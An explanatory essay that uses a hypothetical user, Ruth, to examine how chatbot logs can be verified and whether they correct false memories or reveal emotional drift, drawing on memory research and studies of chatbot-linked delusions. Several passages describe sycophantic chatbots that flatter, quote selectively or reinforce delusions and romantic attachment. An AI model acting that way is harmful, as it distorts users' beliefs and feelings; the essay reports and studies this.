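Confer, a chatbot from Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, combines protected hardware with encrypted storage. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot*, the user's device generates and stores the encryption key, and people with the necessary skills can check the code the service runs. Briefly's *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did* quotes an Ars Technica report that also says Confer stores conversations encrypted and the key stays on users' devices.

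If this works as described, the company cannot read Ruth's March conversation and quietly remove the apology. It could still lose the stored file or give her an older version, and she could detect the older version only if she had kept a recent hash.

Encryption also makes Ruth more responsible for keeping the record. If she loses the key and has no readable copy, the provider cannot recover the conversation for her. It also cannot give the text to a court or confirm her account of it. Because Ruth holds the key, she could encrypt an invented conversation as easily as a real one. A stranger would need a signature from the attested software, or some other evidence, to tell the two apart.

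### Models on the user's own computer

Ruth could avoid the provider by running a model on her own computer. Local software can give her the fullest record, because it can log every message, saved memory and hidden input, along with a hash of the model file. If the assistant denied Dana's apology in September, Ruth could see exactly what text the model had received before it answered. However, Grigor and colleagues observe that most people who use AI agents prefer outside services for convenience, and the same is probably true of chatbot users.

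A user who runs the assistant at home would still have to check that the software logs everything, because an app can hide instructions or discard old notes even there. She would also need a backup, since a broken disk could destroy both the assistant and its history.

A local record is weak evidence for anyone else because Ruth controls every part of it. If she published the model file and settings, a stranger might be able to reproduce the reply by rerunning the model, if the software and hardware allow exact repetition. That would show that the model could have produced the sentence in response to that input, but not that Ruth had the conversation in March.

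A complete monthly copy with an outside timestamp would give Ruth most of what she needs to check her own memory. A notary is worth the effort mainly if she expects a dispute with someone who won't take her word.

| Method | Does it convince Ruth? | Does it convince a stranger? | Does it show that nothing is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved copy | Yes, if she trusts her device | No | No |
| Hash chain with outside timestamps | Yes, and it reveals later edits | Only that the text existed by that date | No, but it reveals entries removed after a timestamp |
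| Notarised web session | Yes | Yes, if they trust the notary, but only about what the server sent | No, it covers only what the server returned in that session |
| Attested hardware that signs exchanges | Yes, if the hardware is secure | Yes, if they trust the chip and its physical protection | No, she can withhold exchanges |
| Encrypted assistant | Yes, while she has the key | Not through encryption alone | No |
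| Local model | Yes, including hidden inputs if the software logs them | No | To Ruth, if the software logs everything, but not to a stranger |

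## Does reading the record correct a false recollection?

Suppose Ruth kept a complete copy of the March conversation and has good reason to trust it. She opens it in September and finds her own message saying that Dana apologised. She now knows what she wrote, but she may still remember a birthday that ended without an apology. She also has to decide how much the message proves about what happened.

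### What the March message can settle

Ruth might want to check any of three statements. They sound alike but need different evidence:

| Statement | What a genuine transcript can do |
|---|---|
| "I told the assistant that Dana apologised." | Settle it |
| "In March I thought that Dana had apologised." | Show that Ruth said so, and when, but not whether she meant it |
| "Dana apologised." | Support it, but not settle it |

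The transcript shows what was said in the chat, but a denial is harder to check. A single mention in any message would make "I never mentioned an apology" false, so the user would need her complete history, including messages she later edited and temporary chats she never saved.

People can agree on the words and still disagree about what they mean. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), three team members judged whether each of 560 chat messages showed a particular behaviour, such as the chatbot endorsing a delusion, after seeing the message and the three before it. All three agreed on 88% of the messages picked at random, but on only 60% of those that a language model had flagged as showing the behaviour. Similarly, if Ruth's message said "Dana sort of said sorry", she could still argue about whether that was an apology.

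The transcript preserves what the user reported at the time, like a dated diary entry. Vanderbilt University's *Brown-Schmidt's study shows benefits, limits of contemporaneous notetaking on memory for conversation* (2023) reports that written notes of a conversation may be more detailed and accurate than what the participants recall later. Ruth's message is therefore better evidence if she wrote it the day after the apology than three weeks later.

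Ruth's March message is still an account written for a particular listener. *Biased retellings of events yield biased memories* describes how people tell the same event differently to different audiences, and how a slanted retelling affected the teller's own impression of the person in the story. If Ruth described Dana generously in the message, writing it might have softened her own view of Dana.

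Pansky, Koriat and Goldsmith (2005) point out that it is virtually impossible to tell which eyewitness account is most accurate without something external to compare the accounts with. The transcript lets Ruth check what was said in the chat, but it is only an older account by Ruth of what happened at the birthday. If Dana apologised by text, her message would be much better evidence. Ruth could also ask her, but Dana would be relying on a six-month-old memory too.

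### John Dean and the White House tapes

The best-known comparison of remembered conversations with a record comes from the Watergate scandal. In June 1973 John Dean, President Richard Nixon's former counsel, gave a Senate committee a 245-page statement describing dozens of meetings. He had no diary or notes, so he went through newspaper clippings and tried to recall what he was doing when each story appeared. His testimony was so detailed that some writers called him "the human tape recorder". The committee then learned that Nixon had been secretly recording everything said in his office.

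Neisser (1981), in *John Dean's Memory*, compared the testimony with transcripts of two meetings. The earlier one took place on 15 September 1972, when a grand jury had just indicted seven men over the break-in at the Democratic Party's offices. Dean had been helping to conceal the White House's involvement and expected Nixon to praise him. Nine months later, he was wrong about most of what he and Nixon had said:

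| Dean's testimony | The transcript |
|---|---|
| Nixon said that Bob Haldeman, his chief of staff, had kept him informed about Dean's work | Nixon did not say this |
| Nixon began by telling Dean he had done a good job | Nixon praised him only later, in different words |
| Dean warned that the cover-up might unravel | Dean predicted that "nothing is going to come crashing down" |
| Nixon said J. Edgar Hoover, the former FBI director, had told him that someone bugged his 1968 campaign | Nixon raised the bugging, but Dean brought up Hoover |

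Neisser found that Dean got both the wording and the gist of the meeting's opening wrong, and suggests that he was remembering the meeting as he wished it had gone. But the transcript showed that Nixon knew about the cover-up, which was the main point of Dean's testimony.

Dean's memory was much better for the first hour of the meeting on 21 March 1973. He had asked to see Nixon alone and delivered a report he had prepared in advance, and he later recalled its gist accurately. Haldeman then joined them for about 45 minutes. Dean forgot almost all of that part and assigned what he did remember to another day. Nixon said several times on 21 March that he could raise a million dollars to meet the burglars' blackmail demands, but Dean placed those remarks on 13 March. The transcript for 13 March does not contain them.

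Dean was confident in his account of the scene, although he got its date wrong. In a passage that Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018) quote in their review of memory for conversation, he says he can "very vividly recall" how Nixon rolled back his chair and leaned over to Haldeman.

Neisser coined the word *repisodic* for a memory that seems to be of a single occasion but draws on many similar ones. Dean often misremembered particular meetings but was right about what had happened across all of them. Similarly, if Dana often lets people down without apologising, Ruth might misremember the birthday as fitting that pattern. The March message would correct her about the birthday but would not show that she was wrong about Dana in general.

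Neisser studied only one man, Dean, who was ambitious and had a great deal at stake. Neisser guessed that Dean reconstructed more than most people would. The transcripts also came from Nixon, who was not a neutral party, and they leave out gestures. For example, Dean testified that Nixon asked him to sit down, which Nixon may have done with a wave of his hand.

Neisser's comparison shows how far a confident recollection can differ from a record, but it too cannot show whether a record corrects memory, because Dean testified before anyone on the committee knew about the tapes. Psychologists have had to run experiments to find out what happens when people learn that they were wrong.

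### Reversing a false memory

Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues (2021), in *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed*, planted false childhood memories and then tried to undo them. Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Unringing the bell*. The participants' parents helped the researchers make up plausible events, such as getting lost or running away. Interviewers then asked each participant about these events on three occasions. With one group, the interviewers were friendly and said the parents had supplied the events. With the other, they also asked participants to imagine the scene, praised any details they offered and urged them to try harder.

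At the end of the third interview, the interviewers explained that a memory can come from a photograph or a family story instead of the person's own experience, and that people partly reconstruct events when they remember them. The interviewers did not reveal until later which events were false.

| Share reporting a false memory | Mild suggestion | Strong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Before the explanations | 27% | 56% |
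| After the explanations | 15% | 23% |

The explanations removed more than half of the false memories in the group under strong pressure. True memories changed less, which matters because a warning that made people doubt all their memories would be a poor remedy. But many people who no longer reported a memory still thought the event had happened. After the explanations, about 60% of the group under strong pressure accepted that the event had happened.

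The researchers contacted the participants again a year later, when all of them had learned the truth. Oeberst and colleagues report that only 5% still had a false memory. Greene and colleagues put the share who still "accept or remember" a false event at about 25%. The two figures are compatible if most of the 25% believed the event happened but didn't remember it. Greene and colleagues add that a few participants may have been right about the event, because a parent could have forgotten that a child had got lost.

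The experiment gave participants explanations but showed them no documents from the time. Ruth has a transcript, which should be more persuasive than a general lesson about memory, though I am extrapolating because the experiment didn't test transcripts. She can see that she described an apology in March and that the assistant denied it in September. If she finds no earlier message in which she doubted the apology, the assistant's denial is a plausible source of her false memory.

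Simply telling people the truth can also help. Greene and colleagues studied 123 people who had taken part in the 2023 "lost in the mall" replication. At the end of the second interview, the researchers told them over a video call that the event was invented and explained where it had come from, without any special lesson about memory. The paper's title describes this debriefing as successful.

In *Debriefing works*, a larger study of false memories of made-up news stories, participants reported remembering 12% of the fake stories at first and 7.25% at a follow-up after the researchers had told them the truth. The rate also fell for fake stories they had not seen before, so the debriefing may have made people more careful about claiming to remember things in general, as well as correcting particular memories.

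### Ceasing to believe a memory without losing it

The psychologist Jean Piaget remembered a man trying to kidnap him when he was a small child, and his nanny fighting the man off. He learned as an adult that the nanny had made the story up. He stopped believing the story, but he could still picture the attack vividly.

New evidence can lead someone to stop believing that an event happened while they still remember it, with the images and the sense of having been there. Psychologists call this a *nonbelieved memory*. After reading the March message, Ruth might accept that Dana apologised and still picture her saying nothing.

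In *Memories people no longer believe in can still affect them*, 106 of 377 people (28%) reported having a memory they no longer believed. One person remembered geese chasing them at their eighth birthday party but suspected the scene came from a television show. On average, people had believed these memories for nine years before rejecting them, and they still believed some of them a little.

A change of belief may be enough for practical purposes. Greene and colleagues cite strong evidence that people act more on what they believe happened than on what they can picture. Ruth is more likely to ring Dana if she believes the apology happened, even if she cannot recall it.

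The correction may still be incomplete. Research on the *continued influence effect* shows that people can keep relying on a claim after it has been retracted. In one experiment, readers continued to attribute a fire to arson even after reading a correction. Ruth could likewise accept that Dana apologised but still treat her as someone who never apologises.

To find out whether the transcript corrected Ruth's memory, researchers would therefore have to ask her at least two separate questions, whether she now thinks Dana apologised and whether she remembers the apology. If they asked only the first, they could mistake a change of mind for a recovered memory.

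### Have chatbot users compared their memories with their logs?

Moore and colleagues come closest to a modern version of Neisser's comparison. They collected chat logs from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The researchers report in one sentence that they interviewed many of these people and that "their accounts corroborate their chat logs".

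*Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) is an interview study of what such episodes were like and how people made sense of them afterwards. Starting in November 2025, its interviewers spoke to nine people from an online community for 60 to 90 minutes each. The study had 15 participants by 8 April 2026, but the published findings cover only the first nine.

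Neither the poster for that study nor *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, the researchers' online summary, describes anyone checking the interviews against the logs, says how many statements were checked, or gives an example of a mismatch. "Corroborate" may therefore mean only that the interviews and logs told the same general story. Dean's testimony also told the same general story as the tapes, even though he invented compliments and moved remarks to the wrong day.

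If the participants had reread their chats before the interview, their accounts could match the logs because they remembered what they had just read. A better test would have them describe the conversations before rereading them. Someone else could then split each description into separate claims and look for each one in the log.

Moore and colleagues mention another kind of check, closer to the third row of Ruth's table. Journalists had investigated some participants' stories and corroborated real-life events described in the chats. A log alone could not have shown that those events happened.

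Deciding what counts as "the log" takes some care. ChatGPT's exports keep replaced answers on separate branches, so Moore and colleagues had to choose one branch of each conversation to analyse. They used the current branch if the file identified it, and otherwise the longest. They also left out entries marked as hidden. These choices are reasonable for studying thousands of messages, but they could mislead someone checking her memory of a single answer.

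### How checking can go wrong

Ruth might search her history for "forgot my birthday", find her complaint and stop there. She would have read a genuine message and taken it as confirmation of her mistaken recollection. She may be especially likely to do this if she is already angry with Dana and wants to be right.

People can still read a complete record selectively. Nixon published his transcripts with a foreword in which he insisted that they discredited Dean. Dean was delighted to learn of the tapes because he expected them to prove him right. Both men had strong reasons to read the same conversations in their own favour.

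An altered record could do more harm than no record. If someone deleted the apology from the March conversation, Ruth would still recognise her own phrases and the details of that week, and might trust the rest because of them. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* notes that falsely suggesting to people that a real event never happened can affect their memory, as can suggesting that an invented one did. Ruth should therefore check a hash or signature before she reads the conversation. If she reads a false version first, she may remember it even after the check shows that the record was altered.

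#### Asking the assistant

Asking the assistant "Did Dana apologise?" would be quicker, but if the assistant uses the same misleading saved memory, it may repeat the mistake. Asking for a summary of the transcript is better, though Ruth then sees only the parts the assistant includes.

An assistant quoting the record to Ruth might choose the parts it expects her to like. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study an ideally rational user talking to a sycophantic chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made the user less likely to become confident of something false, but did not remove the danger. An assistant could mislead Ruth in the same way by quoting five genuine messages about the forgotten birthday and leaving out the one about the apology. The paper's result comes from simulated conversations, so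 it does not show how often this happens to real people.

People do ask chatbots for this kind of help. One person Yang and colleagues interviewed said, "I tried to get it to help me analyze the spiral." The poster does not report the result.

A model that has no wish to flatter anyone can also misread a log. Moore and colleagues used one of Google's Gemini models to label their 391,562 messages, then compared a sample of the labels with the majority view of three human readers:

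| | Full sample (560 messages) | Random half (280 messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Messages the model flagged | 299 | 49 |
| Flags the readers agreed with | 183 (61%) | 19 (39%) |
| Examples the model missed | 8 of 191 (4%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |

The random half better indicates how the model would do on ordinary conversation, because the other half consisted of messages it had already flagged. In the random half, most of its flags were wrong and it missed about a quarter of the examples, although 25 examples are too few for a precise estimate. Looking for a mention of an apology should be easier than judging whether a message endorses a delusion. But Moore and colleagues recommend their tool only for broad statistics or for narrowing down what a person then reads, and that advice still suits Ruth. She could ask a model to find every message about Dana and read those messages herself. She could also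 search for Dana's name to see whether the model had missed any.

### A safer way to check

Most of these problems are easier to avoid if Ruth does things in a particular order:

1. **Write down the recollection before opening the record.** Ruth notes what she remembers, where she thinks the memory came from and how sure she is. If she doesn't know a detail, she leaves it out.
2. **Separate the claims.** "I told the assistant about it" and "Dana apologised" go on different lines, because the transcript can settle only one of them.
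3. **Check that the copy is genuine.** She compares its hash or signature with the one she kept, and makes sure that the export covers the whole period.
4. **Search with neutral words.** "Dana" and "birthday" are better than "never apologised". She reads all the matches, including those that go against her.
5. **Read the original passage with the conversation around it.** She looks at what she had asked, what the assistant had said just before, and whether either of them later corrected it. If she can, she also looks for edited messages and replaced answers.
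6. **Look elsewhere for what happened.** For the apology itself, she checks her texts from Dana or asks her.

The note in step 1 preserves what Ruth remembered in September. Without it, she could read about the apology and feel that she had known about it all along. She would then have no way to tell that her memory had been wrong, or to look for what had changed it.

The advice to leave gaps comes from Dean's cross-examination. Senator Howard Baker pressed him repeatedly for Nixon's exact words. Dean first admitted that he could not recall Nixon making one of the remarks, but under further questioning he supplied a compliment and agreed that it was close to the exact language. He also insisted that he had told Nixon the matter was "contained", a word that is not in the transcript. Neisser thinks the questioning may have made Dean more willing to vouch for exact words, and more credible to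 his audience. Ruth could put the same pressure on herself if she tried to write a complete scene.

One objection to writing anything down is that it could reinforce a mistake, since recalling something makes it easier to recall again. According to Vanderbilt University, the note-takers in Brown-Schmidt's study retained more of a conversation than their partners did, but not necessarily more accurately. Ruth can reduce the risk by keeping the note short and opening the transcript soon afterwards, instead of going over the false version for a week.

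None of these studies tested the whole procedure, and none tested any step of it by having people check their memories against their own chatbot transcripts. Its support comes from research on note-taking, testimony and implanted memories, so the advice is reasonable but unproven. Researchers could test it by asking volunteers to recall old conversations and then showing them the originals. Half would write down their recollections first, and half would start by searching. If the volunteers consented to some deception, the researchers could alter a detail in a few passages to see who notices. They would need to ask everyone again a month later what they believed and what they remembered.

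## Can a record show emotional drift?

Ruth needed to find only one message to check whether she had ever mentioned an apology. To find out whether six months of conversation have cooled her feelings for Dana or made her fonder of the assistant, she has to compare her messages from March with those from September and judge whether the difference is bigger than her ordinary ups and downs. A complete transcript lets her make that comparison, but it can only show that her wording changed. She needs other evidence to learn what she felt and why it changed.

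### Remembered feelings follow present ones

If Ruth asked herself how she used to feel about Dana, her answer would be unreliable. Memory for emotion becomes less accessible over time, according to *Depression history and memory bias for specific daily emotions*, so people infer how they must have felt from their current view of an event. The more their view has changed, the further the remembered feeling is from the original one. *Retrospective Ratings of Emotions* connects this to work by the psychologists Levine and Safer, who describe how people tend to reconstruct the past in ways that help them cope in the present.

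This could make it hard for people to notice their own drift. If Ruth thinks in September that Dana is careless, she may conclude that she was already tired of Dana in March. Her memory of how she felt in March would have changed along with her feelings, so she would see little change.

People also tend to overestimate how strongly they felt in the past, especially when the feeling was unpleasant. Psychologists call this the *memory-experience gap*. Ruth might therefore remember the forgotten birthday as more painful than it was, even if she had never discussed it with an assistant.

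Researchers have changed remembered feelings by changing how people see someone now. In *Reappraising a Parent can Occur With Non-suggestive Questions*, participants answered writing prompts intended to change how they judged qualities such as their mother's generosity. Their memories of past happiness changed the most, while memories of sadness and anger changed less, possibly because the researchers had written the prompts with love in mind. The study did not involve a chatbot, but an assistant that often asks Ruth whether Dana is reliable would invite a similar reappraisal.

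*Remembering past emotions* explains that remembered emotions also depend on how important a goal seems now. If Ruth has stopped caring about the friendship, she may remember the apology as less of a relief than it was.

*Putting Emotional Memories in Context* uses a theory of how people construct emotions to predict that the words people use for a feeling may also shape how they remember it. Suppose the assistant replied to Ruth in March, "It sounds like you felt betrayed." If she accepted the word, she might later remember feeling betrayed when she had felt disappointed. The message she wrote before that reply would be the best evidence of the difference.

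Ruth wrote her March messages before she knew how the year would turn out, so her September feelings could not affect them. That is their main advantage over her memory. But they show only the feelings she chose to express to an assistant.

### Nineteen chat logs

Some drift is obvious to anyone who reads the log. Moore and colleagues studied the chats of 19 people. One began by asking for career advice and eventually planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another was writing a screenplay and fell in love with a recurring character after the chatbot wrote love letters as that character.

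Detecting smaller changes requires counting how often messages do particular things. Moore and colleagues developed 28 codes, each describing something a message might do, such as express romantic interest or claim that the chatbot has feelings. They started with 53 codes and refined them over three rounds, comparing their own labels with a language model's. The model then scored every message from 0 to 10 on the relevant codes. For most codes, a score of seven or more counted as a match.

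To measure how well the model's labels matched those of human readers, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the 560 test messages, the model agreed with the majority of three readers 77.9% of the time. Chance would have produced about 49% agreement, so the kappa was 0.566. The readers' agreement with each other was 0.613 on Fleiss' kappa, a version for three or more people. Both kappas were lower on the randomly chosen half of the messages, at 0.448 for the model and 0.555 for the readers.

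These averages hide large differences between codes:

| What the message expresses | Model and majority of readers | Readers with each other |
|---|---|---|
| The user feels isolated | 0.900 | 0.933 |
| The user's romantic interest in the chatbot | 0.600 | 0.399 |
| The user's friendly attachment to the chatbot | 0.364 | 0.508 |
| The chatbot's friendly attachment to the user | 0.028 | 0.111 |

Each row comes from only 20 messages, so a few different labels could change it considerably. Still, readers seem to recognise a plain statement of loneliness much more reliably than friendly warmth, and Ruth would be more likely to show warmth. None of the 28 codes measures warmth towards a friend, so she would have to define her own code to study her feelings about Dana.

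#### Flattery and long conversations

Moore and colleagues write in their introduction that signs of sycophancy appeared in more than 80% of the chatbot's messages, but a chart caption gives more than 70%. The chart gives every participant equal weight, which may explain the difference. Both figures include a lot of ordinary behaviour, such as telling a user "You're on the right track" or summarising what the user just said. Without logs from people who were not harmed, nobody can tell whether these 19 received more flattery than other users.

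The researchers also tested whether certain messages went with longer conversations. For each code, they fitted this equation:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (fraction of conversation completed) + error

The exponential of β₁ is the ratio of the expected remaining length with the code to the expected remaining length without it. This ratio was above 2 for romantic interest from either the user or the chatbot, and above 1.5 for messages in which the chatbot claimed or implied sentience.

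Romantic talk may not cause longer chats, since someone already attached to a chatbot is likely to write more, and more romantically. The equation also does not adjust for each person's usual conversation length, so a few romantic users with very long chats could account for much of the pattern. Moore and colleagues describe these results as correlations and call for causal research.

The researchers sought out cases of reported harm and excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the study could not show how common delusions are among chatbot users. They also had no official diagnoses for the participants, and some logs did not cover the person's whole history with the chatbot.

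A more basic gap for Ruth's question is that the paper reports no trend in anyone's feelings over time, even though eleven of the logs had timestamps and covered between 346 and 1,006 days. It describes how often each behaviour occurred and what tended to follow it within a conversation.

### Studies that asked people how they felt

Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Participants filled in questionnaires about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

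The companion paper *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished the experiment. Those who dropped out may have reacted differently.

On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end but socialised less. The researchers had no group that went without a chatbot, so they could not rule out the holidays or the season as the cause. Participants who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But they chose how much to talk beyond the minimum, so people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more.

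Random assignment gives better evidence about the effect of the kind of chatbot. After adjusting for use, the text group ended up more emotionally dependent than either voice group. But the voice groups talked for longer, perhaps because of the voice, and adjusting for a difference that the assignment may have caused partly undoes the benefit of randomizing.

#### What the text missed

Both papers used a language model to look for emotional signs in conversations. Their questionnaires covered things that a transcript contains only if the user happens to mention them:

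| Subject | What text analysis could detect | What questionnaires added |
|---|---|---|
| Affection | Affectionate words and pet names | Whether the person sees ChatGPT as a friend |
| Loneliness | Messages about feeling alone | A loneliness score, including for people who never mentioned it |
| Dependence | Messages about needing the chatbot | Distress at being without it |
| Other relationships | Whatever the person chose to mention | Contact with family and friends |
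| Mood after a chat | The tone of the last messages | A rating made after the daily session |

Survey answers and conversation records sometimes agree. Phang and colleagues compared the two for about 400 ChatGPT users. Those who said they considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations containing affection or requests for support.

Dependence was harder to see in the wording of conversations. In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, the text group wrote the most emotional messages and was also the most dependent at equal levels of use. But heavy users assigned to impersonal topics became more dependent than heavy users who chose their own topics, although impersonal conversations contained little emotion. The researchers suggest that some people may come to rely on a chatbot for decisions and problem-solving. If Ruth began asking the assistant how to answer every text from Dana, a count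 of affectionate messages could stay flat while her dependence grew.

#### Following the same people over time

Phang and colleagues also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months. For users with at least 14 days of activity, they calculated the share of each day's conversations that contained a given emotional sign, then fitted a straight line to the daily shares. A positive slope meant the sign became more common.

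Most slopes were close to zero or negative, but a small group of users showed a clear rise. With thousands of users and many signs, some slopes would be positive by chance. The researchers also lacked the information to tell whether the chatbot or something in the user's life had caused any real increase.

Four weeks or three months is short compared with Ruth's half-year. Moore and colleagues cite a newer paper by Kirk and colleagues (December 2025) on how the effects of human-AI relationships vary with dose and exposure.

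#### Judging one conversation at a time

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers and outside collaborators, examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for a related kind of harm. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their values.

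Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. When beliefs were at risk, the most common subject was what another person thought or felt. Ruth's chats about Dana would fall into this group if, for instance, the assistant said that Dana was "clearly a narcissist".

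However, privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single transcripts, so they could not see a slow change across many conversations. Each of Ruth's chats could seem harmless by itself.

Sharma and colleagues looked separately for signs that harm had occurred, such as regret or an action based on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably underestimates, because people may not realise what has happened or may never return to mention it. Emotional drift would be especially easy to miss, because someone whose feelings have changed gradually may have no regrets to express.

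Ruth's satisfaction with the assistant would not settle the matter either, because users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm.

### Counting Ruth's affectionate messages

Suppose Ruth randomly picks 200 of her messages from March and 200 from September. She removes the dates, shuffles the messages and marks the ones that express affection for the assistant. Hiding the dates prevents her from finding more affection in September just because she expects it. She marks 10 messages from March and 18 from September, so the share rose from 5% to 9%.

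A simple test asks how often a difference this large would arise if nothing had changed:

Combined share = (10 + 18) / 400 = 0.07

Standard error = √(0.07 × 0.93 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.0255

z = (0.09 − 0.05) / 0.0255 ≈ 1.6

The standard error is the typical size of a chance difference between two such samples, and z is the observed difference divided by the standard error. By convention, researchers look for a z above 1.96 or below −1.96. If nothing had changed, a z that extreme would occur 5% of the time, and a difference at least as large as Ruth's would occur about 12% of the time.

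The number of affectionate messages nearly doubled, but chance could reasonably explain the increase. This does not show that Ruth's feelings stayed the same. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 1 percentage point to a rise of about 9, which includes both no change and a large increase. The change would have passed the threshold with 21 affectionate messages in September instead of 18, or with the same percentages in samples of 400, where z would be about 2.2.

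#### Messages from the same evening

The test assumes that each message is independent of the others, but affectionate messages tend to come in bursts. Ruth might thank the assistant warmly five times in one difficult evening. She can learn less about September from those five messages than from five sent in different weeks.

Statisticians correct for this with a *design effect*:

Design effect = 1 + (messages per conversation − 1) × similarity within conversations

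If each month's sample came from 20 conversations with 10 messages each, and the similarity were 0.1 on a scale where 0 means none, the design effect would be 1.9. Ruth's 200 messages would then carry about as much information as 105 independent ones, and z would fall from 1.6 to about 1.1.

Counting conversations instead of messages creates another problem. Phang and colleagues counted a conversation as positive if any part of it contained the sign, and they warn that this favours long conversations. If 1% of Ruth's messages were affectionate and independent of each other, about 10% of her 10-message conversations and about 39% of her 50-message conversations would contain at least one. She could seem to grow fonder of the assistant only because her conversations got longer.

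#### Mistakes by the model

Ruth might have a language model label the messages instead. But in the random half of Moore and colleagues' test, their model missed about a quarter of the examples and wrongly flagged about 12% of the other messages. Those rates cover all 28 codes, so they are only a rough guide to how it would handle affection.

With the same error rates, the model would flag about 30 of Ruth's March messages and about 35 of her September ones. Most flags would be false alarms in both months, and z would fall to about 0.7. Ruth could hardly detect the real increase from 10 to 18 without reading the flagged messages herself.

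#### Looking for everything at once

Ruth might also check all 28 codes from Moore and colleagues for a change between March and September. At a 5% threshold, she should expect 28 × 0.05 = 1.4 false alarms even if nothing had changed. If the codes were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁸, or about 76%. Comparing March with each of the next six months would take 168 tests and produce 8.4 false alarms on average.

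One remedy is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 28 codes, Ruth would then need a z of about 3.1 on any single code, so she would miss many real changes. She would do better to choose one or two questions before opening the transcript. If she has no question in mind, she could look for patterns in one half of her conversations and test the most interesting pattern in the other half.

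### If the change is real

Suppose Ruth repeats the count with more messages and finds a clear rise in affection for the assistant and an equally clear fall in warmth towards Dana. The assistant might have caused both, but Dana might have cancelled three dinners, or Ruth might have moved to a new city and had fewer people to talk to. Her writing style might also have changed, since people can become more playful with a chatbot they use every day without becoming more attached to it.

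The transcript can help Ruth rule out some explanations. If her messages about Dana turned cold on 3 May and the assistant first criticised Dana on 12 May, that criticism did not start the change, though it may have reinforced it. If the criticism came first, it could have caused the change, but so could something that happened outside the chat.

A chatbot and its user also respond to each other. In the logs studied by Moore and colleagues, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages. Some of this increase will be due to romantic messages clustering in romantic conversations. The order of the messages does not show which side was responsible for the growing attachment.

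Ruth would learn more about causes from a small experiment on herself. Each Sunday she could toss a coin to decide whether to discuss Dana with the assistant that week, then rate her feelings for Dana when the week ends. Because the toss doesn't depend on what Dana has been doing, good and bad weeks should, over time, be split fairly evenly between the two conditions.

Half a year would give her only about 13 weeks of each kind, and the effects of one week might carry over into the next. Knowing which kind of week it was could also affect her ratings. And the experiment could only show how discussing Dana affects her now, not what happened between March and September.

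### Mood reports kept outside the chat

Once or twice a week, Ruth could write down how she feels, which would fill some of the gaps in the transcript. An entry might read: "14 June. Dana 6/10, assistant 7/10, my mood 5/10. Dana cancelled dinner." It takes a minute and records something she might never tell the assistant.

These reports should stay out of the chat, because an assistant that reads them could comment on them or save them to memory, and either could influence the next report. A paper notebook is enough if only Ruth needs convincing. If others need convincing too, she could add the outside timestamps described earlier.

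Regular entries are better than entries prompted by events. If Ruth writes only when Dana has upset her, the notebook will make the friendship look worse than it is. She should also write at the same time each day, since *Retrospective Ratings of Emotions* reports that tiredness biases how people describe their feelings, both at the time and later. Writing before she opens the assistant would keep that day's conversation from affecting the entry. She should avoid looking at her previous scores before writing, or she may repeat them.

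Comparing the reports with the transcript would help Ruth interpret both:

| Affection for the assistant in the chat | Affection in the mood reports | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Ruth has probably become fonder of the assistant |
| Rises | Stays the same | She has changed how she writes, or her ratings miss the change |
| Stays the same | Rises | She has feelings that she does not express in the chat |
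| Stays the same | Stays the same | Neither record shows a change, but a small one could still have occurred |

The notes about events are as useful as the numbers. If Ruth's rating of Dana drops in the week of the cancelled dinner and stays low, she has an explanation that does not involve the assistant. If it drops during an uneventful month when she discussed Dana with the assistant every evening, she has a reason to reread those conversations.

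Mood reports also have weaknesses. Ruth may skip the weeks when she feels worst, and her idea of a 6 may change over half a year. Rating a friend every week could also make her dwell on the friendship's faults. She could reduce that risk by rating several people instead of only Dana.

She also has to start before she suspects a problem. If she begins in September, she cannot rate Dana as she would have in March, because she would be relying on the memory she wants to check. For the earlier months, her best evidence would be whatever she wrote at the time, in the transcript and in her messages to Dana.

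## What could an outside auditor find that a user could not?

Even if Ruth had kept careful mood notes since March, they would cover only her. Suppose she finds that the assistant criticised Dana in a third of her conversations with it. It might talk about everyone's friends that way, or only about hers because of a note in its saved memories. The criticism might also have started when the provider changed models in June. To choose between these explanations, she would need to know what happened to other users.

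An auditor with access to many accounts could compare them. If criticism of friends became more common across all of them in the week a new model arrived, the model would be a more likely cause than anything Dana did. The auditor could also find people who wrote much the same things as Ruth and check whether the assistant answered them differently.

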